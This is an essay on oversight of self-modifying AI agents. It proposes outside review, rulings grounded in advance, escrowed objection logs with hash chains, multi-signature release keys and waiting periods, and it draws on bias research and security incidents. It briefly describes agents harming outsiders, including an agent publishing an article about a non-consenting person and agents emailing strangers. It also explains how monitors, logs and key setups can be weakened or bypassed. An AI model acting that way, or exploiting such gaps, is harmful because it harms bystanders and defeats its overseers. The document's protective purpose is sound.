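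The score started at 2.0 and rose to 7.0 with the new description and the memories. After Tallam restored the original description, it fell only to 5.4, so (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 68% of the shift remained. Someone comparing the restored description with the original would have found no difference, although the agent was still behaving quite differently.

The experiment used five tasks and one family of models, with a model from that family as the judge. The memories also recorded what users wanted, so the agent may simply have been following their preferences. That would make the 68% result less surprising, but it would still be a problem for a developer who thought they had undone the change.

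A second pilot by Tallam used ten tasks, two small models from different companies and a measure that needed no AI judge. The memories were general technical questions and answers. Again, the agents' answers didn't return to where they had started when the original description was restored. But answers given with the new description and no memories were about as far from the original ones. The pilot also had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memory. It therefore can't show that memory was the cause, because almost any change to what a model reads may alter its answers.

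Restoring a file may not restore the agent's behaviour, so anyone who claims that a change is easy to undo should test the agent's behaviour after undoing it.

### A rule for choosing

Vermeule's advice to look for other protection gives a way to sort changes. A change needs a second person if it removes any one of the three protections that normally limit the damage when a developer wrongly overrules an objection. First, the critic is still there to object to the next bad change. Second, the developer can undo the mistake after noticing it. Third, if the developer is the one who suffers, they have a strong reason to notice.

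The developer should therefore send a change to a second person if it affects the critic, is hard to undo, or can harm people who did not consent. The last column applies this rule to the 40 objections that the developer overruled in the invented month.

| Send out a change that | What to ask | Overruled objections that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Affects the critic | Could it alter what the critic checks, reads, records or can block? | 3, including one to a looser spending limit |
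| Is hard to undo | Would it take more than a day to restore the old data and the old behaviour? | 2, both to deleting old memories without a backup |
| Can harm people who did not consent | Could it hurt someone who never agreed to use or test the agent? | 3, including one to letting the agent email strangers |

In total, 8 of the 40 qualify, which is 4% of the month's 200 changes, or about two a week. If an outsider spent an hour on each, the month's reviews would take one working day. A developer might be able to pay for that time or review someone else's project in return.

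The first test covers more than the critic's own instructions. In Ouroboros, choosing the low context mode switches off the whole-repository reviewer, so that choice would qualify even though it looks like a way to save money. A change that affects the critic should go to a second person even when the critic has raised no objection, because a critic that is already too weak may not notice that the change would weaken it further. In the invented month, none of the 150 changes without an objection affected the critic.

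Consent has to come from the people who bear the risk. A friend who agrees to test an experimental agent has accepted some of that risk, but Scott Shambaugh never agreed to be the subject of an article by MJ Rathbun. Publishing the article was also hard to undo, because readers could remember it even if it was deleted.

The rule leaves many wrong rulings in place. Suppose half of the 40 overruled objections were sound, in equal proportion among the 8 and the other 32. An outsider who never made a mistake would then correct 4 wrong rulings and leave 16. Those 16 are the tradeoff for keeping the developer's speed and knowledge, and they are acceptable only because the developer can reverse them and bears most of the consequences. If a sample of past rulings showed that the developer was nearly always wrong, it would make sense to send out more.

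### Keeping the sorting honest

A developer who decides case by case whether a change needs a second person is still judging their own work. When a deadline is close, they can easily convince themselves that they could probably fix a change that is hard to undo. Ordinary code should sort as many changes as possible by checking them against a list of protected files and actions. The list should count as part of the critic, so that removing an entry also requires a second person.

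Soualhi and Suleiman recommend settings that name required reviewers for sensitive folders and prevent automatic merging there. They also want at least one human other than the author to approve each change. In a one-person project, if the agent is the recorded author, the developer counts as that other human and can approve the change alone. The rule therefore has to exclude the developer by name, along with any account the developer controls. Even then, an owner with full control of the repository can usually turn the setting off, so the outside reviewer should receive a notice whenever it changes.

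Some changes will be hard to classify in advance, particularly those that affect strangers. When the list doesn't make clear whether a change needs a second person, the developer should send it to the outsider. Some of these reviews will waste the outsider's time, but the outsider can say so and suggest a clearer entry for the list.

There may be no time for a second person to review an urgent change. If the agent is already emailing strangers, the developer should stop it at once without asking anyone. But if the repair means restoring a version with a weaker critic, the developer can keep the agent switched off until the second person has looked at that version.

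Small changes are harder to handle because they can add up, as the harmless memories did in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Tallam considers this gradual drift the main danger with self-modifying agents. A developer might loosen the agent's habits in thirty steps, each easy to undo and too minor to send to the outsider. The outsider should therefore also see, once a month, the total difference between the current agent and the last version they examined, and the results of the same behavioural tests on both.

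## Writing the grounds for a ruling in advance

A developer who sends out only the riskiest changes still rules alone on most objections, including 32 of the 40 that the developer overruled in the invented month. Even an honest developer can rule badly. According to Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, much of the harm from conflicts of interest comes from unintentional bias, which affects well-meaning professionals too.

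The developer can limit this bias by writing down, before the critic runs, what would settle each kind of objection. Experiments on self-serving judgement give this approach some support and suggest where it is likely to fail.

### One case file, two readings

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments in which pairs of people negotiated over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one side and gave both sides the same case file. Before negotiating, each person privately predicted what a judge would award and could earn a bonus for getting close. People on the motorcyclist's side predicted about $14,500 more, on average, than those on the driver's side.

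In another experiment, some pairs learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only afterwards. The two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600 when people knew their side first, but by $6,900 when they read the file first. Of the pairs who knew their side first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people evaluate information selectively, which means that much of the bias arises while they read.

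Telling bargainers about the bias did not reduce it. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the gap between predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%.

A developer usually wants the change, so they already have a side when they read an objection to it. But they can decide what makes an objection good before they know which change it will count against.

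### Biased even in private

A developer might give a biased ruling while privately knowing better. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people can drop a partisan view when they are paid to be accurate. In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. The agents first advised their own side. They then gave an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter saw, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation set by a panel of eight professors.

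The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents received a flat fee and gained nothing by favouring their side, but the method of payment made no significant difference. The agents also underestimated how much their role had affected their valuations. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by an average of $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

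In a further experiment with another 112 people, Moore and colleagues also asked the buyers and sellers for private valuations and paid them for accuracy. Sellers' valuations averaged $18.4 million and buyers' averaged $11.0 million. The buyers and sellers were in the position closest to a lone developer's because they had a direct stake in what they were judging. The bonuses were only a few dollars, so larger ones might have produced more careful answers.

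Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules left room for judgement. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

Half the auditors had to say what the right accounting would be before they judged the company's version. This made no detectable difference, so committing to an opinion early may not keep people honest. The auditors already knew whom they were working for, so their own opinions could be biased as well. A developer who already favours a particular change when writing the grounds could have the same problem.

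### Investing again in one's own choice

Despite objections, a developer may also keep working on a change because it was their idea. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, business students played a manager who had to give $10 million of research funding to one of two divisions. They then learned how their choice had turned out and divided another $20 million between the two. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who received bad news gave 64.8% of the new money to their original choice, while those who received good news gave it 46.0%. The effect was weaker when someone else had made the first decision.

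Later evidence is much less clear. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven similar comparisons with 365 students, using decisions about advertising and product design. The students reinvested an average of 54.1% after bad news and 55.2% after good news. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) used Staw's scenario in Polish, also with 365 people. Participants put more money into the division that was doing well, whether or not they had made the first choice.

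Some newer studies are more favourable to Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for his result. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news meant a financial loss. But FORRT's database of repeated studies lists one failed replication and one with mixed results in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

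Even Staw's original result doesn't show that the students made a mistake, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, the case gave too little information to tell which division was the better investment. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey offer a simpler explanation for the effect of responsibility in *Preference-based escalation*. They argue that people who chose an option usually preferred it from the start, while a group that had the choice made for it includes people who would have chosen differently. If so, the developer would still be a poor judge of a change they had chosen.

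A lone developer often invests more effort than money, and the evidence about effort is even weaker. Bogdanov (2026) notes that a series of direct replications failed to confirm an earlier finding that people stick with a choice because it took more mental work.

The proposed remedies have a mixed record too. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found conditional support in a working organisation for separating the first decision from later ones. Holding people accountable for their decisions looks less promising, because FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt to replicate the benefit. On this evidence, a developer has more reason to worry about reading an objection selectively than about escalation.

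### Sponsors, original authors and assessors

Scientists also judge work in which they have a stake, and their results are on public record. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions. Standard checks of trial quality did not explain the difference.

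Sponsors may simply test more promising products. But they can also skew the evidence from sound trials by comparing their drug with a weak alternative or not publishing a disappointing result. A developer who runs every test honestly can likewise skew the evidence by choosing which tests to run.

Makel and colleagues (2012) looked at replications in leading psychology journals and found that about 92% succeeded when at least one of the original authors took part, compared with about 65% when none did. The gap doesn't measure bias alone, because the original authors may know better how to run the experiment. But they may also repeat a mistake they haven't noticed or leave a failed replication unpublished. A developer who reruns their own test after their AI system objects has the same advantages and weaknesses.

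Medical trials provide the closest evidence on whether a judge should know whose work they are judging. In some trials, two assessors examine the same patients, but one knows who received the treatment and the other is "blinded". Researchers calculate an odds ratio for the treatment's effect from each assessor's findings, then divide the informed assessor's ratio by the blinded assessor's. A result below 1 means that the informed assessor saw more benefit.

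Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) did this for 21 trials and found a considerable exaggeration, 0.64. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three such studies, covering 83 trials, and found a smaller effect of 0.86, with a range of 0.81 to 0.92 compatible with their data.

The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), reached a different conclusion. It compared blinded trials with unblinded trials and found no evidence of an average difference in estimated treatment effects, whether the people who knew about the treatment were patients, healthcare providers or assessors.

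The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Comparing two assessors of the same patients holds nearly everything else constant, while separate trials can differ in many ways that hide or mimic an effect of blinding. The comparison between trials is also imprecise. Pitre and colleagues found only one adjusted estimate of this kind for assessors, which was 1.04, with a range of 0.88 to 1.22. That range includes no effect, but also an exaggeration of 12%, close to the 14% from the trials with two assessors. However, researchers may be most likely to use two assessors when they already suspect bias, so those trials could overstate the usual problem.

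MetaBLIND concluded that blinding may matter less than people often believe, but that trials should keep it as a safeguard. The same advice suits a developer. Hiding whose change is under review takes little effort and probably helps most when the ruling requires judgement, such as deciding whether an answer is good enough. It will make little difference when the ruling depends on whether a program crashed.

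### Deciding before the results are in

Many researchers now guard against their own bias by preregistering a study, which means filing a dated plan of the hypothesis, measurements and analysis before they see the data. They can still try other analyses later, but readers can tell which ones were added afterwards.

Developers should write down the grounds for a ruling in advance because people who choose a test after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the ruling they want. Suppose a harmful change has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent tests. If the developer names one test in advance, the change is approved 20% of the time. If the developer runs all five and cites any test the change passed, it is approved about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), even if the developer reports every result truthfully.

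A registered report goes further than preregistration because reviewers examine the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal can promise to publish the results whatever they are. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used this format to repeat an older study. In the first stage, documented in *Reply to decision letter #187*, five reviewers commented on the plan. Several objected that if people completed all three experiments in one session, their earlier answers might affect later ones. The researchers had to answer this objection before they knew which answer would suit their results.

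Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

Bias doesn't explain all of that gap. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often because someone doubted the original result, and researchers may also choose the format for riskier ideas. Of the registered reports that tested new hypotheses, 50% found support.

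Suppose a study has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. If a share *p* of the hypotheses is true, the expected share of positive results is 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). A result of 44% would mean that about 46% of the hypotheses were true. But no value of *p* gives 96%, because even if every hypothesis were true, only 90% of the studies would find support. On these assumptions, better hypotheses could explain much of the gap, but there must also have been some selection of results.

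A developer who starts writing grounds in advance should read their own figures with similar care. If they begin to uphold more objections, their earlier rulings may have been biased, or the critic may now be raising better objections.

### A procedure for written grounds

None of the experiments described here tested the effect of having developers of self-modifying agents write down their grounds in advance. The procedure below comes from bargaining and research, so it is a reasonable precaution with no measured success rate.

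1. **Write what would uphold an objection.** Do this before the critic runs. Name the test, the number of cases and the result that would count. For an objection in prose, the ground could be that the critic supplies an input on which the new version fails and the developer can reproduce the failure.
2. **Write what would overrule it.** This evidence has to answer the objection itself. Lower costs or a waiting customer don't show that the critic is wrong. If the developer is willing to trade some errors for a saving, the grounds should say how many.
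3. **Set a date for the ruling.** Say what happens if the date passes. The safest default is to keep the change out or, if it is already live, to undo it.
4. **Hide whose change it is.** A script can remove names, dates and the agent's explanation from what the developer sees. It can also shuffle the outputs of the old and new versions.
5. **Write the ruling.** Record the finding, the ground it met and the date, along with any departure from the procedure.

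The first two steps are deliberately in this order. Asking what would prove the critic right is similar to listing weaknesses, which helped Babcock and Loewenstein's bargainers.

A developer can't write separate grounds for 200 changes a month, and trying to would bring back the problem of having a particular change in mind. Writing them for kinds of objection, such as "makes answers worse" or "spends more than the limit", works better. A handful will probably cover most of a critic's objections. When an objection fits none of them, the developer can keep the change out until a second person has looked at it, then write a new ground for the next such case.

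Hiding the proposer is difficult in a one-person project, because the developer may recognise a change they have been waiting for. Hiding which version produced which result is usually easier. A developer comparing two answers to a question may be unable to tell which came from the new version, even if they know what that version is supposed to do. If they can still tell, for example because the new version writes much shorter answers, they should note this in the ruling.

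### One objection, from grounds to ruling

In this invented example, an agent answers its developer's research questions by reading web pages. On Monday 1 June, the developer writes the grounds for ruling on objections to any change meant to save time or money. The developer keeps 60 old questions for testing and has marked ten of them as essential.

On 9 June the agent proposes reading only the first 2,000 words of each page, which would cut its running costs by 40%. The developer had asked it to find savings and would like the change live before a demonstration on Friday. The critic runs each version three times on all 60 questions and objects: "Nine questions produced different answers. The missing facts may come after the first 2,000 words."

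Different answers aren't necessarily wrong, so someone has to judge them. A script collects the 54 answers to the nine questions (three per question from each version), removes the labels and shuffles them. The developer marks each answer right or wrong, and the script then matches the marks to the versions.

| Part of the grounds | What the developer wrote on 1 June | What happened |
|---|---|---|
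| Uphold if | At least two questions break, or one essential question does. A question breaks if the old version is right all three times and the new one is wrong all three times | Four questions broke, none of them essential |
| Overrule if | The test is complete, no more than one question breaks, and it is not essential. Savings do not count | The test was complete, but too many questions broke |
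| Ruling due | Three days after the objection. Without a ruling, the change stays out | Due on 12 June, made on 11 June |

The definition of "breaks" is strict because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If each version gets a question wrong at random one time in ten, the question will appear to break less than once in a thousand tests.

The developer now notices that three of the four broken questions concern products they no longer research. Without those three, only one question would have broken and the change could have gone live before Friday. The point may be perfectly fair, but it occurred to the developer only after they saw which questions had failed. The ruling reads:

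> I upheld the objection on 11 June because questions 12, 31, 44 and 58 broke and the limit is one. None of the four is essential. I marked the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Three of the questions are about products I no longer research. I have asked to replace those three, but the change would apply only to future objections.

Replacing the test questions would affect what the critic checks, so under the earlier rule that request goes to a second person. Friday's demonstration uses the old version. The agent then revises its proposal to include reading later paragraphs that contain words from the question. One question fails in the new test, and the developer approves the change, which saves 25%.

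The procedure took the developer a few days and reduced the saving. It may also have produced the wrong answer, if the three old questions were irrelevant. But an outsider can see what the developer decided, what evidence it used and what remains uncertain.

### Grounds that don't bind

Vague grounds still leave the ruling to the developer's discretion. If the grounds are "Uphold if the change makes answers noticeably worse," a developer in a hurry can decide that the difference isn't noticeable. A developer can test the wording by giving the grounds and a few old objections to someone else. If that person often reaches a different ruling from the same evidence, the wording needs work. Some disagreement will remain, as it did among the clinicians who reviewed the Korean hospital alerts.

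Grounds can also be precise but far too lenient. The developer in the example could have written down in advance that twenty questions were allowed to break. Like the auditors who gave their own opinion first, the developer would then have committed early to a biased standard. Developers can check for this by applying the grounds to old changes they later had to undo. If the grounds would have allowed most of those changes, they are too lenient.

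The developer might also rewrite the grounds after an objection arrives. Sometimes the old wording is bad, and following it would block a harmless change. The developer should then be able to depart from the grounds, but should leave the original text in place and record the ruling as a departure. New wording should apply only to later objections. A reader can then count the departures, and if there are many, the grounds aren't constraining the developer. This depends on proof that nobody altered the original text, which requires a copy outside the developer's control.

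### Why disclosure is not enough

Developers should tell users that they built the system, profit from it and rule on its objections. But disclosure can't replace the procedure, because it doesn't improve the rulings and may make the bias worse.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure by asking people to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advisers who had seen them more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high.

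| What the advisers earned more for | Average value the advisers suggested | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, without telling the estimators | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, with the estimators told | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate more, raising their suggestions by $4.00. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their own estimates rose by $1.33. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning, and the estimators had no way to know how large a discount to apply. Cain's dissertation on the shortcomings of disclosure suggests that some organisational settings make them worse and others less serious.

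Judging a jar of coins is very different from judging software, and a developer's users may be better at spotting exaggeration than the estimators were. But they would face the same difficulty with a developer who reports overruling 40 of 50 objections and discloses a financial interest. The disclosure gives readers a reason to distrust the 40 rulings but no way to tell which ones are wrong. If the developer also publishes the grounds and the test results, readers can check the rulings.

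## Holding objections and disputed changes in escrow

Published grounds and rulings let readers check a developer's decisions, but only if the developer didn't rewrite them before publishing. Readers can rule that out only if someone else has held a copy from the start.

Escrow is an old arrangement for two parties who don't fully trust each other. A third party holds money or documents and hands them over only under conditions that both accepted beforehand. A house buyer, for example, may pay a deposit to an escrow agent, who passes it to the seller when the sale goes through. In escrow review, a third party holds a disputed change to an AI system, or the record of the objection, and releases it only under stated conditions. Because escrow review is a proposal rather than an established practice, the evidence for it comes from other uses of escrow and from fields that rely on public logs,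 shared keys and delays.

### What to deposit

A developer can deposit four things, separately or together.

| Deposit | What it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The objection record | The developer deletes or softens an objection later | It covers only objections that the critic recorded |
| A snapshot of the system, including its memory | Nobody can examine or restore the version in dispute | It may contain private data, and it may not run |
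| The test set | The developer drops awkward questions, or the agent learns the answers | The questions go out of date |
| A key without which a change can't go live | The change goes live before anyone rules on it | It works only if the developer can't get around the lock |

The key gives its holder the power to delay a change, while the record, the snapshot and the test set only preserve evidence. A developer who isn't ready to give anyone that power can still deposit the record, which costs almost nothing.

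Companies that depend on specialised software have long used snapshots in a similar way. The supplier deposits the program's source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business or stops maintaining the program. The deposit is useful only if someone can turn it into a working program, so some escrow agents offer to test this. HIVE's software passed its tests but didn't build, so it would have been useless in escrow. If an agent's developer rents the language model from another company, a snapshot of the agent can't include the model's weights, and that company may later withdraw the model.

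### Escrow for reports of misconduct

Escrow can also hold information. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes it for reports of sexual harassment, which victims are often reluctant to make alone. A victim deposits a report, and the escrow agent forwards it to the authorities only after receiving a set number of other reports about the same person. Ayres and Unkovic note that real information escrows usually give the agent little discretion, so the agent just checks whether the conditions hold.

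This suggests that escrow review needs two outsiders with different jobs. The holder keeps the deposits and tracks the deadlines, which requires reliability but no knowledge of code. The other makes the outside ruling, a ruling by someone who neither built the system nor answers to its developer.

The non-profit service Callisto applied a similar idea at American universities. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, in a 2026 article, report that its early users were six times more likely to report an assault, although this is Callisto's own figure and people who chose the service may already have been more willing to report. Callisto later stopped relying on universities to adopt it because they tended to put their reputations before the survivors. Since 2023, anyone with an American university email address has been able to use it directly. A developer's business partner would be a poor escrow holder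 because it would have a similar conflict of interest.

Most deposits in such a system are never released. Callisto says that 15% of the entries in its two-year pilot led to a match, while Dordulian Law Group's *Callisto* reports matches for about one in 40 survivors who opted in. The service also receives false deposits. According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, assailants often enter their own details, so a legal counsellor checks each report before putting anyone in touch.

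The evidence from Callisto applies only partly here, because Callisto is mainly meant to help people who are afraid to speak first. An internal critic will object whenever its instructions lead it to, and the danger is that the developer will suppress the objection. Matching could still be useful for minor objections. For example, the holder could keep them sealed until the critic has raised the same fault three times, then pass them to the outside reviewer.

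### A record that shows deletions

A hash chain lets an outsider detect a deleted objection without reading any of the objections. It uses fingerprints, or hashes, like the ones Ouroboros computes, which change if anyone edits the text. Each entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the entry before it.

Suppose a critic records three objections. The fingerprints here are invented, and real ones are much longer.

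| Entry | Objection | Fingerprint of the entry before | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new version costs twice as much | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | The change deletes old memories without a backup | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | The change lets the agent email strangers | a94b | 52d0 |

The critic's software sends the latest fingerprint, 52d0, to an outsider. The developer then deletes entry 2. Entry 3 still contains the fingerprint a94b, which no longer matches any entry, so anyone who checks the log will see that an entry is missing.

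A developer who deletes entry 2 can repair the gap by rewriting entry 3 to follow entry 1. Entry 3 then contains entry 1's fingerprint, 7c1e, instead of entry 2's, a94b, so its own fingerprint changes from 52d0 to, say, e83f. The shortened log is consistent and would pass a check on the developer's computer, but an outsider who holds a copy of 52d0 would see that it doesn't match e83f. The developer has no practical way to make a log without entry 2 end in 52d0.

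An outsider can use a fingerprint of the log to detect that someone altered it, but can't recover a missing objection from the fingerprint, so serious objections should go into escrow in full. The software should send a fingerprint after every entry, before the developer sees the objection. If it sends one only on Mondays, the developer can delete Tuesday's objection before any fingerprint includes it.

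Software for this already exists. MakerChecker, an open-source tool for controlling AI agents, keeps its log as a signed hash chain that outsiders can check without access to the system. It also prevents whoever requested an action from approving it. But its demonstration set-up prints both the requester's key and the approver's key for the person who installs it, so a lone developer who keeps both can request an action and approve it. If they also hold the signing key, they could rebuild and re-sign the whole log undetected unless someone outside has a fingerprint of the original.

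### Logs that nobody reads

Public certificate logs use related methods on a far larger scale. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from one of many approved issuers. In 2011 attackers broke into a Dutch issuer and used its keys to create hundreds of false certificates. Issuers now list certificates in public logs, and many browsers reject any certificate that doesn't appear in at least two logs. The logs let a website's owner find a false certificate, though they don't prevent it from being issued.

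The owner still has to check the records. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how a Croatian issuer created twelve certificates for one of the company's best-known internet addresses without permission, apparently as a test. The first dates from February 2024. Cloudflare didn't respond until September 2025, after outsiders had raised the alarm. By then, its staff had misjudged two private reports about the certificates.

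Cloudflare runs such logs, sells security services and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. But its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses, and it had left alerts off for some of its own domains because there were too many to review. It found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

A lone developer's log will have far fewer readers than a public certificate log, so someone should have the job of reading it. That person should receive only the entries that need a decision. In the invented month, those would be the 8 disputed changes that need a second person.

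### Release keys

A release key can stop a change before it goes live, whereas a log reveals a bad ruling afterwards. Each holder signs new versions with a separate digital key, and the server that runs the agent accepts a version only if it has enough valid signatures. The developer must not be able to reconfigure that server alone, or they could remove the requirement. Like the second person who guards against another XZ Utils backdoor, holders should be able to refuse a version but not publish their own.

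Requiring every holder's agreement is risky. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key to its election results among three trustees. Nobody could read the results without all three parts, and one trustee lost his. The association had to hold the election again, this time requiring any two parts. heise online's *WTF* points out that this slightly weakens security, since two trustees could now act together.

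To calculate the tradeoff, suppose each outside holder would approve one in ten harmful changes and be unreachable one time in ten, independently of the others. The developer wants the change, so they will always sign.

| Signatures needed | Harmful changes approved when everyone is available | Chance that enough holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| One outside holder | 10% | 90% |
| All three of three outside holders | 0.1% | 72.9% |
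| Any two of three outside holders | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Any two of three, with the developer as one of the three | 19% | 99% |

Requiring approval from two of three outside holders is a good compromise. The arrangement in the last row looks similar, but the developer is one of the three holders and needs only one of the other two to agree. That makes it worse than having a single outside holder. A developer who advertises "two of three" approval should say who the three are.

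### Three signatures at Bybit

These figures depend on the holders making mistakes independently. That condition failed in what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft, because the holders all relied on the same screen.

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from a wallet belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The wallet was controlled by a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, and at least three people had to sign each transfer. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains that the attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the web page where Bybit's staff approved transfers. They altered the page to show an ordinary transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets.

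The transaction the staff actually signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with the attackers' own. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. He said every signer had seen the correct address on the screen, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) found in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that carefully checking the signing data could have prevented the theft. But part of that data was a long string of characters that people can't read, and Bybit had approved a similar-looking transaction a month earlier. They conclude that the signers trusted the web page and that designers should expect people to do this. They suggest a simpler wallet whose transactions people can read, and an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules.

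The theft closely parallels a disputed change because the signers approved new code for a system that other people relied on. An outside reviewer who sees only the developer's summary is in much the same position as Bybit's signers. The reviewer should receive the exact change from the holder, calculate its fingerprint on their own computer and approve that fingerprint. The server can then reject any other file. This ensures that the reviewer approves the right file, but they still have to understand it.

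### Waiting periods

A delay between approval and release gives people time to notice a mistake. The trading platform Drift had no such delay when thieves took about $285 million from it on 1 April 2026. Any two of the five members of its security council could approve a transaction, and BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) describes how the thieves had tricked two members into signing transactions that handed over control of the platform.

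The thieves had used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, so they could collect the signatures in advance. When the council's membership changed on 27 March, the first signatures became invalid, but the thieves had new ones within days. On 1 April they took control and made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. BlockSec, which sells security services to such platforms, argues that a delay would have given Drift time to block the transfer of control. It also recommends approvals that expire or that the signer can revoke.

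Software updates provide more systematic evidence. Many projects automatically install new versions of the packages they depend on, so a malicious version can spread within hours. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of real packages. A strict one-day wait before installing any new version would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases.

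Developers who use such delays tend to keep them simple. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied a delay feature in GitHub's automatic update tool. Of the settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days, and few projects set different delays for different kinds of update. So a single waiting period for all disputed changes is probably more realistic than a detailed schedule.

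But a delay works for packages partly because other people install the new version first. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that those who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. A lone developer can't benefit in this way, because nobody else is running the disputed version of their agent. They will probably learn nothing from a 72-hour wait unless someone uses the time to read the change and test it on an isolated copy.

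### One disputed change over 72 hours

In the invented month, two of the eight disputed changes would delete old memories without a backup. Suppose the developer puts one of them into escrow. The agent proposes deleting every note more than 90 days old because searching 6,400 notes slows it down. The critic objects: "Some of these notes may record requests that the agent still has to follow. There is no backup."

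| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Deposit | A script sends the holder the objection, the exact change, an encrypted snapshot that includes the memory, and the latest fingerprint from the log |
| Monday, 10:00 | Notice | The holder confirms that the deposit is complete and notifies the developer, the outside reviewer and a substitute. The 72 hours begin |
| By Tuesday, 10:00 | Written reply | The developer answers that the notes are mostly summaries of web pages, which the agent can read again |
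| Wednesday, 11:00 | Question | The reviewer asks how many notes record a request from a person. The developer searches and finds 31 |
| Thursday, 09:00 | Ruling | The reviewer upholds the objection, because the agent can't recover those 31 requests from anywhere else |
| Thursday, 10:00 | Lapse | If the reviewer and the substitute had both failed to rule, the default would have applied |

The holder then records the ruling and returns the change unreleased. The developer can propose a version that keeps the 31 notes. If that version also includes a backup, it might be easy enough to undo that it no longer needs an outside ruling.

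The time limit starts when the holder confirms receipt, so a developer can't let it run out by making an incomplete deposit. The written reply lets the reviewer draw on the developer's knowledge of the system. It also goes on record beside the objection, and neither side can revise it after the ruling. The reviewer can uphold or overrule the objection but can't rewrite the change, since they would then be judging their own work.

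Snapshots can contain private information about the agent's users. The holder can store the encrypted snapshot without being able to read it, while the reviewer keeps the key. If the developer held the only key, they could make the evidence useless by losing that key.

### When nobody rules in time

An escrow agreement has to specify what happens to a change if the reviewer doesn't rule on it by the deadline. If the default is refusal, the reviewer can block any change by doing nothing. This protects people the change could harm, but is unfair to a developer whose reviewer is lazy or overworked. If the default is approval, the developer gains from every missed deadline, and so would have a reason to choose a busy reviewer and to make deposits just before a holiday.

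Refusing the change is the better default when the outside reviewer misses a deadline on any of the 8 objections in the invented month. Suppose half of those objections are sound and the reviewer misses one deadline in four. Two cases will lapse, and on average one of them will involve a sound objection. Refusing both changes delays one useful change, which the developer can submit again, while allowing both releases a harmful one. These 8 cases went to an outsider because the damage might be hard to repair or fall on strangers.

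Holding disputed changes in escrow can still block useful ones. *Who Verifies the Graph?* (2026) tested a program that consults a map of causes and effects, which can be wrong, to decide whether an agent may act. In the experiments, a rule of refusing every action that a further check had flagged or couldn't test eliminated all the wrongful approvals. But it recovered none of the useful actions that the program had rejected because its map was wrong. The paper recommends reporting wrongful inaction alongside wrongful action. Similarly, the escrow holder should publish how many cases lapse, because a high number would suggest that the developer needs a different reviewer.

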